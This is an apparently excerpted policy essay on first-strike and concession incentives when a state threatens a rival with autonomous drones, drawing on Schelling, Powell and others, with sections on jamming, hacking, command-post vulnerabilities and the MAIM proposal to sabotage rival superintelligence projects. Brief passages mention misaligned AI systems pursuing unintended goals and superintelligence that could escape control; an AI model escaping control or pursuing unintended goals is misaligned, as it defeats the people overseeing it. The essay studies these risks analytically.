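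Ellsberg also defined the probability of attack differently, as whatever the government believes it to be, and he included deliberate attacks as well as unauthorised ones. Schelling started with only the risk of an attack that a player "should not" make, then worked out what both players would decide. Ellsberg's formula gives the risk of attack a government will tolerate before striking first, but it doesn't predict what the opponent will do. He did suggest, citing Schelling, that mutual fear matters most when both sides have a low critical risk.

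A threatener can lower the critical risk by making peace unpleasant. Ellsberg noted that losses in a limited war, foreign policy failures or trouble at home could all make a government value the absence of all-out war less. In the example without the new missiles, if a long standoff reduces the value of peace to the Soviet Union by 20, the critical risk drops from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. Threatening a rival with uncontrolled forces may therefore both raise the risk of an attack on it and lower the level of risk at which it would rationally strike first.

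### When neither side can be sure what the other thinks

Schelling's players know each other's *P* exactly, but a real rival can only estimate it, perhaps from a few test flights and intercepted messages. That alone wouldn't change much, because if the rival thinks *P* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and the threatener knows this, the rival can use the average of 0.3. The bigger problem is that each side may have private information that affects how likely it is to attack.

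In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that a very small chance of facing a determined aggressor can be enough to make everyone act aggressively. In their simpler version, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), each leader privately knows how costly it would be to act aggressively. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, attacking a peaceful opponent brings a gain of 1, and being attacked while peaceful costs 60. Only the 2 per cent of leaders whose cost is below 1 would attack no matter what.

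But leaders with costs of up to about 2.2 would rather attack than accept a 2 per cent chance of losing 60, so the share who attack rises to over 4 per cent. That larger risk leads those with costs of up to about 3.6 to attack too, and so on, until everyone attacks. Schelling's own game had failed to produce this kind of spiral. The spiral can also stop early. If costs ranged up to 100, some leaders would rather be hit than fight, and only about 2.4 per cent would attack. A small manufactured risk could start the same process, since leaders fear being attacked whatever the reason for the attack.

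In these models, talking can almost eliminate the danger if determined aggressors are rare enough. The leaders exchange messages before acting, and although they give up nothing by sending them, the messages reveal enough about their intentions for most of them to trust each other. But Baliga and Sjöström noted that talk can't solve a problem that comes from an imperfect warning system. The same should be true of faulty drones, because a leader can sincerely want peace and still not know whether the software will misfire. Showing the rival that the drones have reliable safeguards might help, but it would also remove the threat.

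An even smaller doubt can make striking first rational. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that receive slightly different information about how much peace is worth. Each knows that the other may have received worse news and be about to attack. When the groups are evenly matched, peace survives only if a group gains more by waiting when the other waits than it loses by waiting when the other attacks.

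Schelling's safe example fails this test. With both values of *P* at 0.2, waiting is better than attacking by 0.24 if the other player waits, but worse by 0.4 if the other player attacks. Schelling assumed that two players who both see that peace is best will trust each other to choose it. Without that trust, and with the same *P* on both sides, the threshold falls from 1 − *h* to 1 − 2*h*. That is a fall from 0.7 to 0.4 when *h* is 0.3, and from 0.5 to zero when *h* is 0.5. Schelling's formula is therefore better read as the most risk that peace could survive, not as a level that is safe to approach.

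People don't always follow these calculations. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) ran a laboratory game in which two players earned money over many rounds and either could wipe out the other's earnings. Striking first brought no money but protected the player from being struck. The researchers found no sign that people struck out of pure nastiness, but players strongly feared that others would. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that this fear led up to 80 per cent of them to strike. The 2019 study extended the game by letting players buy weapons. Strikes were much rarer in the new game when players couldn't see how well armed their opponent was, because attacking a better-armed opponent meant destroying oneself. A threatener may therefore benefit if its rival doesn't know whether a raid would succeed, even though ignorance about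 intentions tends to make fear worse. The players had only a few dollars at stake, so these results may not carry over to nuclear war.

### Small accidents, limited attacks and strikes that miss

Schelling's players can only attack or hold back, so they cannot concede. Ellsberg was slightly more flexible because he let "wait" stand for the best available alternative to an all-out strike. A better alternative makes waiting more attractive, which raises the critical risk.

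The rival may also have a milder option than war. Suppose that jamming the drones' radio links always keeps them on the ground, that the threatener doesn't treat it as an act of war, and that it leaves the rival with 0.95 on Schelling's scale whether or not the drones would have attacked. With *h* at 0.5, jamming is better than waiting once *P* passes about 3 per cent, whereas an all-out attack isn't worthwhile until *P* reaches 50 per cent. The rival may therefore interfere with the drones when the risk is far too small to justify a major attack.

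The game also treats every mistaken attack as a full surprise attack. That makes sense for a nuclear force, but a patrol drone that sinks one coastguard ship hasn't started a general war. A rival that loses the ship and stays calm still has a payoff much closer to 1 than to −0.5. For conventional drones, the number to compare with the threshold is the chance that an accident happens *and* grows into a major war. If an accident has a 60 per cent chance of happening during a crisis, and one accident in ten would lead to such a war, that chance is only 6 per cent. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a rival would start a war over a few unpredictable drones, and it also makes the threat weaker than the accident rate suggests.

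The last assumption is that a strike on a peaceful threatener always succeeds. A strike might instead destroy all the drones only three times out of four, with the survivors attacking the rest of the time and leaving the rival with a payoff of −0.5. A strike on drones that would not have attacked is then worth 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

Retaliation on a nuclear scale has a much larger effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the minimum value of a successful first strike that would justify the attempt: (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π. Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is a fixed loss from striking, whatever the outcome. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 2, success has to be worth about 13 when the chance of it is 90%, and 104, more than the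 damage from failure, when the chance is 50%.

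## Why a threatened state may wait or concede instead of striking

The players in Schelling's game cannot back down. That may make war look more likely than it is, since a government frightened enough to consider striking first might drop its claim instead. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that nobody strikes in some crises, even though striking first would bring an advantage.

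### Leaving a crisis before it becomes a war

When both sides have second-strike capability, even a successful first strike brings terrible losses. But a government that thinks war is almost certain may still prefer to start it, as the least bad choice left. Powell began with this worry and found general conditions under which such an attack never happens. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that together decide whether a crisis is stable.

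An example much simpler than Powell's games shows how the option of giving way can make a first-strike advantage irrelevant. Two nuclear powers are in a standoff. Each would lose 90 in a war it starts and 100 in a war the other starts, so the critical risk is 90 per cent. Either can also end the crisis by giving way and losing 6. As a government's estimate of the risk of attack rises, it passes 6 per cent long before 90. Above 6 per cent, the government expects to lose less by giving way than by waiting, so it leaves the crisis well before it would want to strike. Its opponent can work this out, and so has little reason to fear a first strike or to launch one.

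The example depends on three assumptions. A government must be able to give way in time, doing so must end the danger, and it must leave the government better off than starting a war would. The last assumption fails if the demand is for something like national surrender. Autonomous forces put the other two in doubt, because a machine might fire before the other side has received the concession, or go on patrolling and fire a week later.

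Powell's *Stability and the lack of control*, a book chapter that went online in 2009, describes a large class of games in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero. A crisis falls outside that class if a machine can start such an exchange whatever leaders choose, because the probability is then above zero. It doesn't follow that leaders would strike first on purpose, since the added danger might come entirely from the machine.

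Most autonomous forces can't start a nuclear exchange. If a patrol drone sinks a coastguard ship, both governments can still choose to stop, as Pauly and McDermott would point out. But the sinking may make it harder to concede. Suppose public anger over the dead sailors doubles a government's loss from conceding, from 6 to 12. Between the two nuclear powers, this increase hardly matters, because 12 is still far below 90. It matters much more when the alternative to conceding is a small raid on a drone base, which might bring very little loss.

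The same chapter extends the result to more than two nuclear powers. With *M* powers, a crisis is completely stable if the probability of war needed to justify a first strike is greater than (*M* − 1)/*M*. This threshold is 50 per cent for two powers, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five. One way to read the fraction is as the chance each power faces that another will fire first, if all *M* are equally likely to do so. If every power would strike once war seemed 60 per cent likely, the test guarantees stability between two of them but not among three. A crisis that fails the test may still end without war.

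As O'Neill (1990) points out in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, Powell's 1989 result also assumes complete information, meaning that each side knows what the other can do and how much it values each outcome. O'Neill observes that in models with complete information and foresight, governments tend to use escalation as a tool, whereas models that limit what governments know usually predict that governments will lose control of events. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two richer versions of an escalation model and found that the answer could switch from no preemption to preemption, depending on the game's structure and the values of the outcomes. So although Powell's result proves that an advantage in striking first isn't enough to cause a war, it can't show that any particular crisis is safe.

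### Holding on for another week

A rival can avoid striking by conceding, but it can also wait and hope that the threatener gives up first. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) describes brinkmanship as a series of unpleasant choices between quitting and holding on a little longer at a somewhat greater risk. Governments that behave this way may be very reluctant to run risks, but they are even more reluctant to back down.

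Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept to prevail. Resolve is higher when prevailing is worth more or conceding would be worse, and lower when a nuclear strike would be worse. For example, a government that would lose 6 by conceding, nothing by prevailing and 100 in a nuclear strike has a resolve of 6 per cent.

If both sides know whose resolve is greater, there is no crisis. The less resolute state knows it will eventually have to back down, so it does better to concede before running any risk, even if it doesn't know the exact levels of resolve. Crises happen only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one. Threatening a rival with forces that might escalate on their own is therefore safest when the threatener is already known to be more resolute, because the rival concedes without the machines having to act. When resolve is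 uncertain, both sides may live with the danger for weeks to find out whose is greater.

To see why a rival might keep waiting, suppose the threatener's drones carry a one per cent risk of starting a war each week. With the same losses as before, another week of waiting adds an expected loss of 1. The rival can still concede next week at a loss of 6, but it avoids that loss if the threatener gives way first. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of the threatener giving way that week is more than about 16 per cent. A rival that makes the same hopeful estimate every week could wait for months, and each decision would look reasonable at the time. But both states can be wrong if the threatener is making the same calculation with similar hopes.

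A state holds out longer when it is protected against the worst outcome. In his 2003 article, which was mainly about the American plan for a national missile defence, Powell concluded that the system would make a hostile new nuclear state somewhat more likely to back down. But unless the system was extremely effective, it would probably also raise the risk of nuclear weapons hitting the United States, because a better-protected government would press its interests harder even if it didn't overestimate its defences. The same reasoning applies to a rival that can shoot down some of the threatener's weapons. If its defences cut its loss in a war from 100 to 50, its resolve doubles from 6 to 12 per cent, and it will accept risks that would previously have made it concede.

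While the rival waits, it can also frighten the threatener. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, modelled plans to attack an opponent's nuclear forces. In these models, the plans need only convince the opponent that there is some chance the state would attack as a last resort, even if the state has no confidence that the attack would succeed. A rival could use a visible ability to bomb the drones in the same way. The threatener would then have to consider that prolonging the standoff endangers its own forces, and might lower its demands.

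### Comparing all three choices

A simple calculation with invented numbers can compare waiting, striking and conceding. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published model. Striking here means a limited attack on the autonomous forces, not the start of an all-out war.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | The rival's loss if there is a war | 100 |
| *P* | Chance that the autonomous forces start a war if the rival waits | 10% |
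| *c* | Direct cost of striking the forces | 2 |
| *s* | Share of the risk that a strike removes | 80% |
| *t* | Chance that the strike itself sets off the war | 3% |
| *K* | Price of conceding | 6 |
| *r* | Chance of war that remains after conceding | 0 |

The expected costs are then:

- Waiting: *P* × *L*
- Striking: *c* + [*t* + (1 − *t*) × *P* × (1 − *s*)] × *L*
- Conceding: *K* + *r* × *L*

Suppose the rival counts war as a loss of 100. Waiting leaves a 10 per cent chance of war, which is an expected loss of 10. A strike has a 3 per cent chance of causing the war it was meant to prevent, and otherwise cuts the risk to 2 per cent. The total chance of war after a strike is therefore 4.94 per cent, and adding the strike's direct loss of 2 gives an expected loss of 6.94. Conceding brings a loss of 6, the smallest of the three, so the rival concedes.

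If a 2 per cent chance of war remains after the rival concedes, perhaps because the drones stay in the air, its expected loss from conceding is now 8. Its expected loss from striking is still 6.94, so it strikes. Any remaining risk above 0.94 per cent makes striking the smaller loss.

A less effective strike makes conceding the best choice again. If the rival can remove only 20 per cent of the risk, perhaps because it can't find most of the drones, its loss from striking is 12.76, compared with 10 from waiting and 8 from conceding. It therefore concedes, even though some danger remains. Whether real attackers can achieve a high *s* with a low *t* depends on the type of force and how well its owner protects it.

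These figures are much closer together than those for the two nuclear powers, where a government would concede once the risk passed 6 per cent and strike only if it passed 90 per cent. Here, if the rival had to choose only between waiting and striking, it would strike once the risk passed about 6.2 per cent, because a raid on some drones is so much less harmful than a nuclear war. If it could also concede, it would do so at a slightly lower risk. Small changes in how much it would lose by conceding, or in the danger that would remain afterwards, can therefore decide whether it concedes or attacks.

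The calculation also shows when a threatener can make its rival concede by raising the risk. In the table, the strike is again 80 per cent effective, and the last three columns differ in how much risk is assumed to remain after the rival concedes.

| Risk if the rival waits | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Choice if no risk remains | Choice if 2% always remains | Choice if a fifth of the risk remains |
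|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 5.78 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 10 | 6.94 | Concede | Strike | Strike |
| 20% | 20 | 8.88 | Concede | Concede | Strike |

If conceding removes all the danger, the rival waits at low levels of risk and concedes at higher ones, as the threatener hopes. If conceding always leaves a 2 per cent risk, the rival strikes when the risk is between about 6.2 and 15.5 per cent. Above that it concedes, because even a fairly successful strike would leave too much danger. But to raise the risk to 20 per cent, the threatener must first pass through the range in which the rival would strike.

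In the last column, the risk that remains after the rival concedes grows in proportion to the risk from waiting, so making the drones twice as dangerous also doubles the danger to a rival that has complied. With these numbers, striking is better for the rival than conceding however large the risk becomes, so the threatener could not get a concession by making its forces more frightening.

Real governments don't know these probabilities and may care about more than expected losses. The figure for waiting also leaves out the chance that the threatener backs down first, which would make waiting more attractive. The calculation also assumes that a successful strike lets the rival keep what it was defending. If the threatener can rebuild the drones in a year, the rival gains less from a strike than calculated.

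### The promise that goes with the threat

As Schelling saw, a threat works only if the rival will be safe after complying. His roulette wheel meets this requirement because its owner can stop it once the rival complies. A risk that would continue even after the rival complied gives it a reason to strike instead.

The danger can continue even when the threatener is sincere, because complying takes time. Suppose the rival agrees to leave the disputed island but needs two weeks to remove its troops. If drones with a one per cent weekly risk of starting a war keep patrolling until the last soldier has left, the rival faces a risk of about 2 per cent while complying. In the starting example, that is enough to make a strike the better choice.

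The threatener could ground the drones as soon as the withdrawal begins and send them back if it stalls. This would give up some pressure on the rival, which might load a few trucks and then stop. But it would also remove most of the danger that would make striking attractive. The threatener could announce the rule in advance, so the rival knows what it has to do and when the patrols will end.

Such a promise is hard to keep with forces that are dangerous because their owner can't fully control them. Until the rival complies, the owner wants to be able to say that it can't guarantee restraint, but afterwards it has to guarantee it. It can do both if it can reliably recall the drones but can't predict what they will do on patrol, but not if the danger comes from drones that ignore orders or keep fighting when they lose contact. The rival may even have caused this problem itself, if the jamming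 that protects its ships also blocks the order to return.

The rival also has to believe the promise. A public demonstration that every drone returns on command could help convince it, but could also reveal the recall signal, which the rival might then copy or block.

A rival may also doubt a promise to make no further demands. A commitment problem arises when two sides could both gain from a deal but at least one can't trust the other to keep it. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a common mechanism connects preventive wars with preemptive attacks. Autonomous forces could contribute to both. A rival that gives up the island may also lose the radar station there, which would make a later raid on the drones harder. If it expects the threatener to return next year with another demand of the same size, it will lose 12 by conceding twice, compared with 6.94 from one strike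 that settles the matter. It may then strike while it still can, even though the first demand alone was worth accepting.

### Brinkmanship or firestorm

When leaders lose some of their control over escalation, the result depends on what they would gain by acting first. One typology of nuclear crises sorts them by two features. The first is whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The second is how far leaders can control escalation, whatever level it reaches. Together these give four types of crisis:

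| | Weak incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders control escalation | Stability-instability, such as the 2017 Doklam standoff between India and China | Staircase, such as the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan |
| Leaders may lose control | Brinkmanship, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 | Firestorm, such as a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

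In a stability-instability crisis, nuclear use is so unlikely that both sides feel fairly free to use conventional forces. In a staircase crisis, the risk is that a leader deliberately escalates too far. In the Kargil War, Pakistan had the weaker army and threatened to use nuclear weapons first, but both governments had a good idea of what might provoke nuclear use. India kept its forces on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, even though this meant heavier casualties. If some of India's aircraft had been autonomous, a navigation error could have sent one across the line.

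In a brinkmanship crisis, the type Schelling had in mind, neither side wants to use nuclear weapons first, but both may slip into nuclear war. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models such a crisis. Two states dispute something important to both, but not important enough for either to launch a nuclear first strike. They may still fight a conventional war, which could become nuclear. A state's choice of conventional forces therefore affects both its chance of winning and the risk of nuclear war. Sending autonomous drones into such a crisis could change both. If both sides' nuclear weapons are safe from attack, the rival still has time to wait or concede.

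A firestorm, the most dangerous of the four types, has the same loss of control, but at least one side also has a reason to use its nuclear weapons early. A state with a small arsenal may fear losing it in the first hours of a war, and a state with a much larger one may hope to destroy its opponent's weapons before they can be launched. If a drone opens fire, either side may think a nuclear attack is coming next. The state making the threat also needs to signal what it is demanding and how the danger will end, which is hard in a crisis that can escalate so quickly.

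Autonomous forces can reduce control over a crisis and give a rival an incentive to strike first. Drones that patrol a disputed strait mainly reduce control. Underwater drones that follow a rival's missile submarines also make the rival worry about its ability to retaliate, so they could turn brinkmanship into a firestorm. Drones that threaten the radars or communications the rival needs for its nuclear forces have the same effect. A state that wants to create risk without giving its rival an incentive to strike first would have to keep its machines well away from anything the rival needs for retaliation.

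The danger of a firestorm may also keep states out of crises. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), an incentive for one side to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly lowers the probability of conventional war. This is the reverse of the old concern that a very stable nuclear balance makes smaller wars safer to fight. The result suggests that a frightening deployment could lead a rival to avoid a confrontation altogether, but this effect would help little if the rival had already sent troops to the island when the drones arrived.

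The four crisis types concern the first use of *nuclear* weapons, so a crisis can count as brinkmanship even if one side has a strong reason to bomb a drone base with conventional missiles. A rival whose nuclear submarines are safe at sea might not want to start a nuclear war but still want to destroy the drones immediately.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) gives a more general account of when fear leads to restraint. In its model, a challenge is a commitment to start a conflict unless the opponent concedes. If conflict would be very damaging, or moving first brings little advantage, a player becomes less willing to challenge as its opponent becomes more likely to do so. If conflict would be less damaging and moving first brings a large advantage, the player becomes more willing to challenge. A nuclear standoff between states with secure arsenals belongs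 to the first case. A limited dispute in which a few missiles could destroy a whole drone fleet on the ground is much closer to the second.

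## Whether a rival's autonomous forces can be disabled in time

The comparison of waiting, striking and conceding assumed that a raid would remove 80 per cent of the danger and have a 3 per cent chance of starting a war. How realistic those numbers are depends on what the raid hits. A rival could attack the weapons, their bases, the links that carry their orders, their sensors, their command software, or the computing sites that train and run that software. Destroying some of these targets makes an unordered attack less likely, but damaging others could cause one.

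### What a strike would have to reach

Destroying the weapons is the surest way to lower the risk, but the attacker has to find them first, and any it misses may still open fire.

Bombing the base disables a drone fleet more slowly. Without fuel, spare parts and a runway, the fleet stops being dangerous within days, but the drones already in the air keep flying. If a drone that can fly for twenty hours takes off at 11 a.m. and the base is bombed at noon, the drone can stay in the air, armed and with nowhere to land, until 7 a.m. the next day. The danger might well rise during those hours, especially if the software treats an attack on the base as the start of a war.

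When tension rises, a careful commander gets the drones off the runway or scatters them, so the base is a much better target before a crisis than during one. A rival that waits to see how serious the crisis is may lose its chance to strike, which pushes it from preemption towards preventive attack.

Interfering with an autonomous weapon's sensors can stop it from firing or cause it to fire. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, point out that a state can spoof even a very extensive AI surveillance network, so that it delivers false data or none. They describe a state hiding its own missiles from an attacker, but a rival could try the same thing on a patrol drone. A cautiously programmed drone holds its fire when it receives no data, but a designer worried about blinding may have made the loss of data one of the conditions for firing. False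 data may also cause a drone to classify a fishing boat as a warship.

Command software is an even less predictable target. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, distinguishes positive control, which releases nuclear weapons when the proper authority orders it, from negative control, which prevents their use at any other time. Johnson warns that attacks on nuclear command systems can cause either to fail. A rival attacking drones wants to break positive control and leave negative control intact. But in an autonomous weapon, software handles both, so a hacker who damages the code that opens fire may also damage the code that prevents firing.

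*AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that data centres for military AI could become targets, much as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. An attacker might use missiles, hacking or interference with satellites and supply chains, or might stir up local opposition to the power and water projects that a data centre needs. If the site runs the software that steers the drones, destroying it would have much the same effect as cutting their radio link. If it only trains that software, the drones already carry their own copy, so bombing the site would not reduce the immediate danger, though it might delay the next model.

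### When cutting the link releases the weapon

Communication links are the most troubling target, because an attack meant to stop the force may leave it acting without human control. If the rival jams the radio between the patrol drones and their headquarters, the drones will follow a rule written into their software months earlier. Jamming lowers the risk if they are programmed to fly home or circle until the signal returns. But they may instead continue with their last instructions, or treat the silence as evidence that war has begun.

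If autonomous forces keep operating after they lose contact with their commanders, jamming raises the risk of escalation because their owner can no longer call them off. For example, a state that jams the link to a rival's drone prevents the rival's admiral from ordering the drone to leave that state's coastguard ship alone. Bombing the rival's headquarters has the same effect and lasts longer.

A drone fleet that returns home when jammed is of little use against an enemy that can jam it, so its owner has an ordinary military reason to choose the more dangerous rule of continuing the mission. A state that is deliberately creating risk has a further reason, because that rule takes away the rival's easiest way to make the drones safe.

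Software that lets a drone keep fighting on its own is a form of pre-delegation. Systems built to retaliate after an attack has killed the leaders take the idea further.

With Schelling's payoffs, jamming was worthwhile once the chance of attack passed about 3 per cent, but that assumed jamming always kept the drones on the ground. Suppose the drones have a 10 per cent chance of starting a war while their links work. If the rival jams them, the chance falls to zero if they go home and rises to 40 per cent if they carry on. Jamming is then better than waiting only if the rival is more than 75 per cent sure that the drones will go home.

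A state considering a first strike will seldom have good grounds for confidence that it can disable a rival's autonomous forces in time. The 2012 American rule on semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact is public, but a foreign government can't read the code to check that the weapons follow it, and a software update could change their behaviour overnight. A short burst of jamming might show how a few drones react, but it would also warn their owner and might cause one of them to fire.

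### One command post or many

Militaries already worry that an enemy could knock out their headquarters. In a study that the US Air Force requested in 2019, RAND described the service's main command centres as a significant vulnerability and a single point of failure, because their staff and systems are typically together at a forward base. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes large American staffs as similarly vulnerable, because China plans to disrupt their networks with hacking, electronic attack and long-range strikes.

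Torges (2026), *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains how automation could concentrate control much further. In a human military, an order such as "take and hold this island" passes down through many officers, who break it into smaller orders. Any of them can question or delay a reckless order, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Torges imagines machines replacing these officers one level at a time. First a single pilot directs several drones, then a lead drone directs the others. Eventually one person at the top commands a force that carries out every order faithfully, so anyone who takes over command at the top controls the whole force.

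Torges discusses how a state can secure its own command against hackers, coup plotters and misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their makers didn't intend). A rival planning an early strike could exploit the same weakness. It could try to take over the command post and order every drone home, which would be the safest way to end the danger. It could also destroy the post, but that would only cut the links and leave the drones to follow whatever rule their software contains.

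One safeguard that Torges borrows from nuclear command is cryptographic authentication, which lets the weapons reject forged orders. It would keep a rival from recalling the drones, just as it would keep a terrorist from launching them. If a threatener has good authentication, its rival may therefore have only the cruder option of destroying the drones.

Another safeguard is containment, which limits how much of the force any one command post can reach. Suppose instead that a single post controls a whole fleet of drones, and that the fleet has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war during a crisis. A rival's raid on the post has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the drones. If the raid itself has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, it cuts the total risk from 10 per cent to about 3.

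Now split the fleet into ten groups, each with its own base and command post and a tenth of the risk. Ten raids with the same odds still remove 80 per cent of the original danger on average. But all ten succeed only about one time in nine, so some drones will almost certainly survive. And if each raid has its own 1 per cent chance of starting a war, ten of them have nearly a 10 per cent chance between them. The total risk comes to about 11 per cent, so the rival would have been safer doing nothing. (The chances may not add up so neatly. An owner that puts up with the first raid may put up with the rest, or may decide after the third that it is already at war.)

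Spreading drones across twenty islands doesn't protect them much if they all run the same code, because a single flaw could disable them all. This is why Torges's idea of containment includes avoiding shared vulnerabilities.

Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and containment because both protect their control of the force. Commanders have less reason to welcome a check on their own orders, such as a rule that two people must approve any attack. If that is right, autonomous forces may become harder for an enemy to disable well before they become less likely to start a war by mistake.

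Current advice to the US military also favours dispersal. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), recommends using AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which subordinates receive a goal and decide how to reach it. A force with these qualities has no single part whose loss would stop it. But according to a summary of separate RAND research on China, mission command could make Chinese forces more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis. Dispersed command thus makes a disarming strike less tempting, but it also makes escalation without orders more likely.

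A rival may also misjudge which kind of force it faces. According to Johnson, leaders tend to see their adversaries as more centralized and disciplined than they are. A government with that bias would expect too much from a strike on the enemy's headquarters. It would also tend to treat a stray drone's attack as deliberate.

### Switching the force off without killing anyone

Hacking the drones, unlike bombing them, kills nobody if it goes as planned. The attacker may be able to deny it, and the damage may be reversible. A government might therefore approve a hack over a 5 per cent risk that the drones will escalate on their own, even if it would never order an air raid over the same risk.

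A cyberattack's success is much harder to confirm than a bombing's. Satellites can see a bombed hangar, but a hacked drone may look exactly like one that the hack missed. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real system without giving the owner a chance to find the flaw and fix it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop even a rival's AI programme. An attacker would have far less time to hack a fleet in the middle of a crisis.

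Even a successful hack can cause trouble, whether or not the rival reveals it. Rendall and colleagues note that secret cyberattacks might lead a state to enter a confrontation unaware that its forces are already compromised. The threatener would keep pressing its demands because it believed its drones still worked. If the rival reveals the hack to make the threatener back down, the threatener can start repairing the drones.

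The owner may also discover the hack and take it for the start of a larger attack. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iran's nuclear facilities, where they supported air strikes, and against Venezuela in January 2026. An owner that finds an intruder in its command software would reasonably wonder whether air strikes will follow. By contrast, Stuxnet, a virus discovered in 2010 and allegedly created by the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges without an accompanying air raid. But it struck in peacetime, when Iran had less reason to expect one.

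The owner's reaction could decide whether hacking is the milder choice. With the starting values of the earlier cost comparison, a raid had an expected loss of 6.94. A hack that costs a tenth as much as the raid but removes only half of the risk is better only if its chance of setting off a war is below about 1.8 per cent.

### Sensors and links that nuclear forces share

A strike on drones becomes much more dangerous if it also damages something that nuclear forces need. James Acton, a scholar of nuclear strategy, called this *entanglement* in 2018. Trinkunas and Lin, who cite Acton, give the examples of aircraft and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, satellites that warn of both kinds of attack, and communication networks that serve both kinds of forces.

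Suppose a rival stops patrol drones by disabling the satellite that relays their orders, and the satellite also carries messages to missile submarines. The drones' owner sees only that it has lost contact with part of its nuclear force during a crisis, as it would expect to in the first minutes of an attempt to disarm it. Trinkunas and Lin think such misreadings are especially likely early in a war. The rival might announce that it was aiming only at the drones, but the owner could not rely on this, because a rival trying to disarm it could say the same.

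The attacker may not know that the satellite has two uses, or it may know and attack anyway. Trinkunas and Lin describe a newer worry that a state with good conventional weapons will expect its enemy to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack has badly weakened the enemy's nuclear forces. That expectation makes a strike more likely, and the enemy's fear of losing its deterrent makes its response more dangerous.

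A threatener might be tempted to entangle its forces on purpose, running the drones through the nuclear network so that a rival is afraid to attack them. This could discourage an early strike, but it would also add a nuclear risk to any mistaken or desperate strike on the drones. Trinkunas and Lin favour the opposite approach for nuclear forces, with old-fashioned hardwired links and warning systems that are run by people and kept separate from everything else.

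### Sabotaging AI development in peacetime

A rival might also act years earlier, while the AI is still in training. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would sabotage any rival that raced to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities), because it could let one state dominate the others or could escape control. They expected the sabotage to range from secret interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

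*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), describes states threatening to sabotage such projects "preemptively". But unlike a strike on patrol drones during a crisis, this sabotage would be preventive, because the danger lies in what the finished system might do.

The case for acting so early rests on the belief that waiting would be fatal. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives because it can still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with its model of the AI race, in which the winner dominates so completely that the loser has no second strike. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers preventive war particularly plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate the others. A rival that fears a few dozen drones has no such reason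 to act, since it would still have nearly all of its forces after an accident.

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's during the Second World War. These are imperfect precedents for the United States and China, because Germany was already at war with the Allies and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think one might risk war, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba, if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

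The main criticism of MAIM is that nobody would know when to strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr argues that AI progress has no obvious threshold that would justify an attack, and that intelligence about it would be too unreliable to start a war over. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise finds that reliable observation is harder than MAIM assumes. Each side would grow more suspicious as it watched the other, and Mazarr and two colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related sites without nuclear weapons.

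This criticism applies only partly to autonomous forces. A drone base is easier to count and watch than an AI project, and a small fleet doesn't have hundreds of sites. But satellite images can't show what drones are programmed to do when they lose their communications link, and a fleet looks the same whether its chance of firing without orders is 2 per cent or 20. A rival would therefore have to decide whether to strike without knowing that chance, which matters most to the decision.

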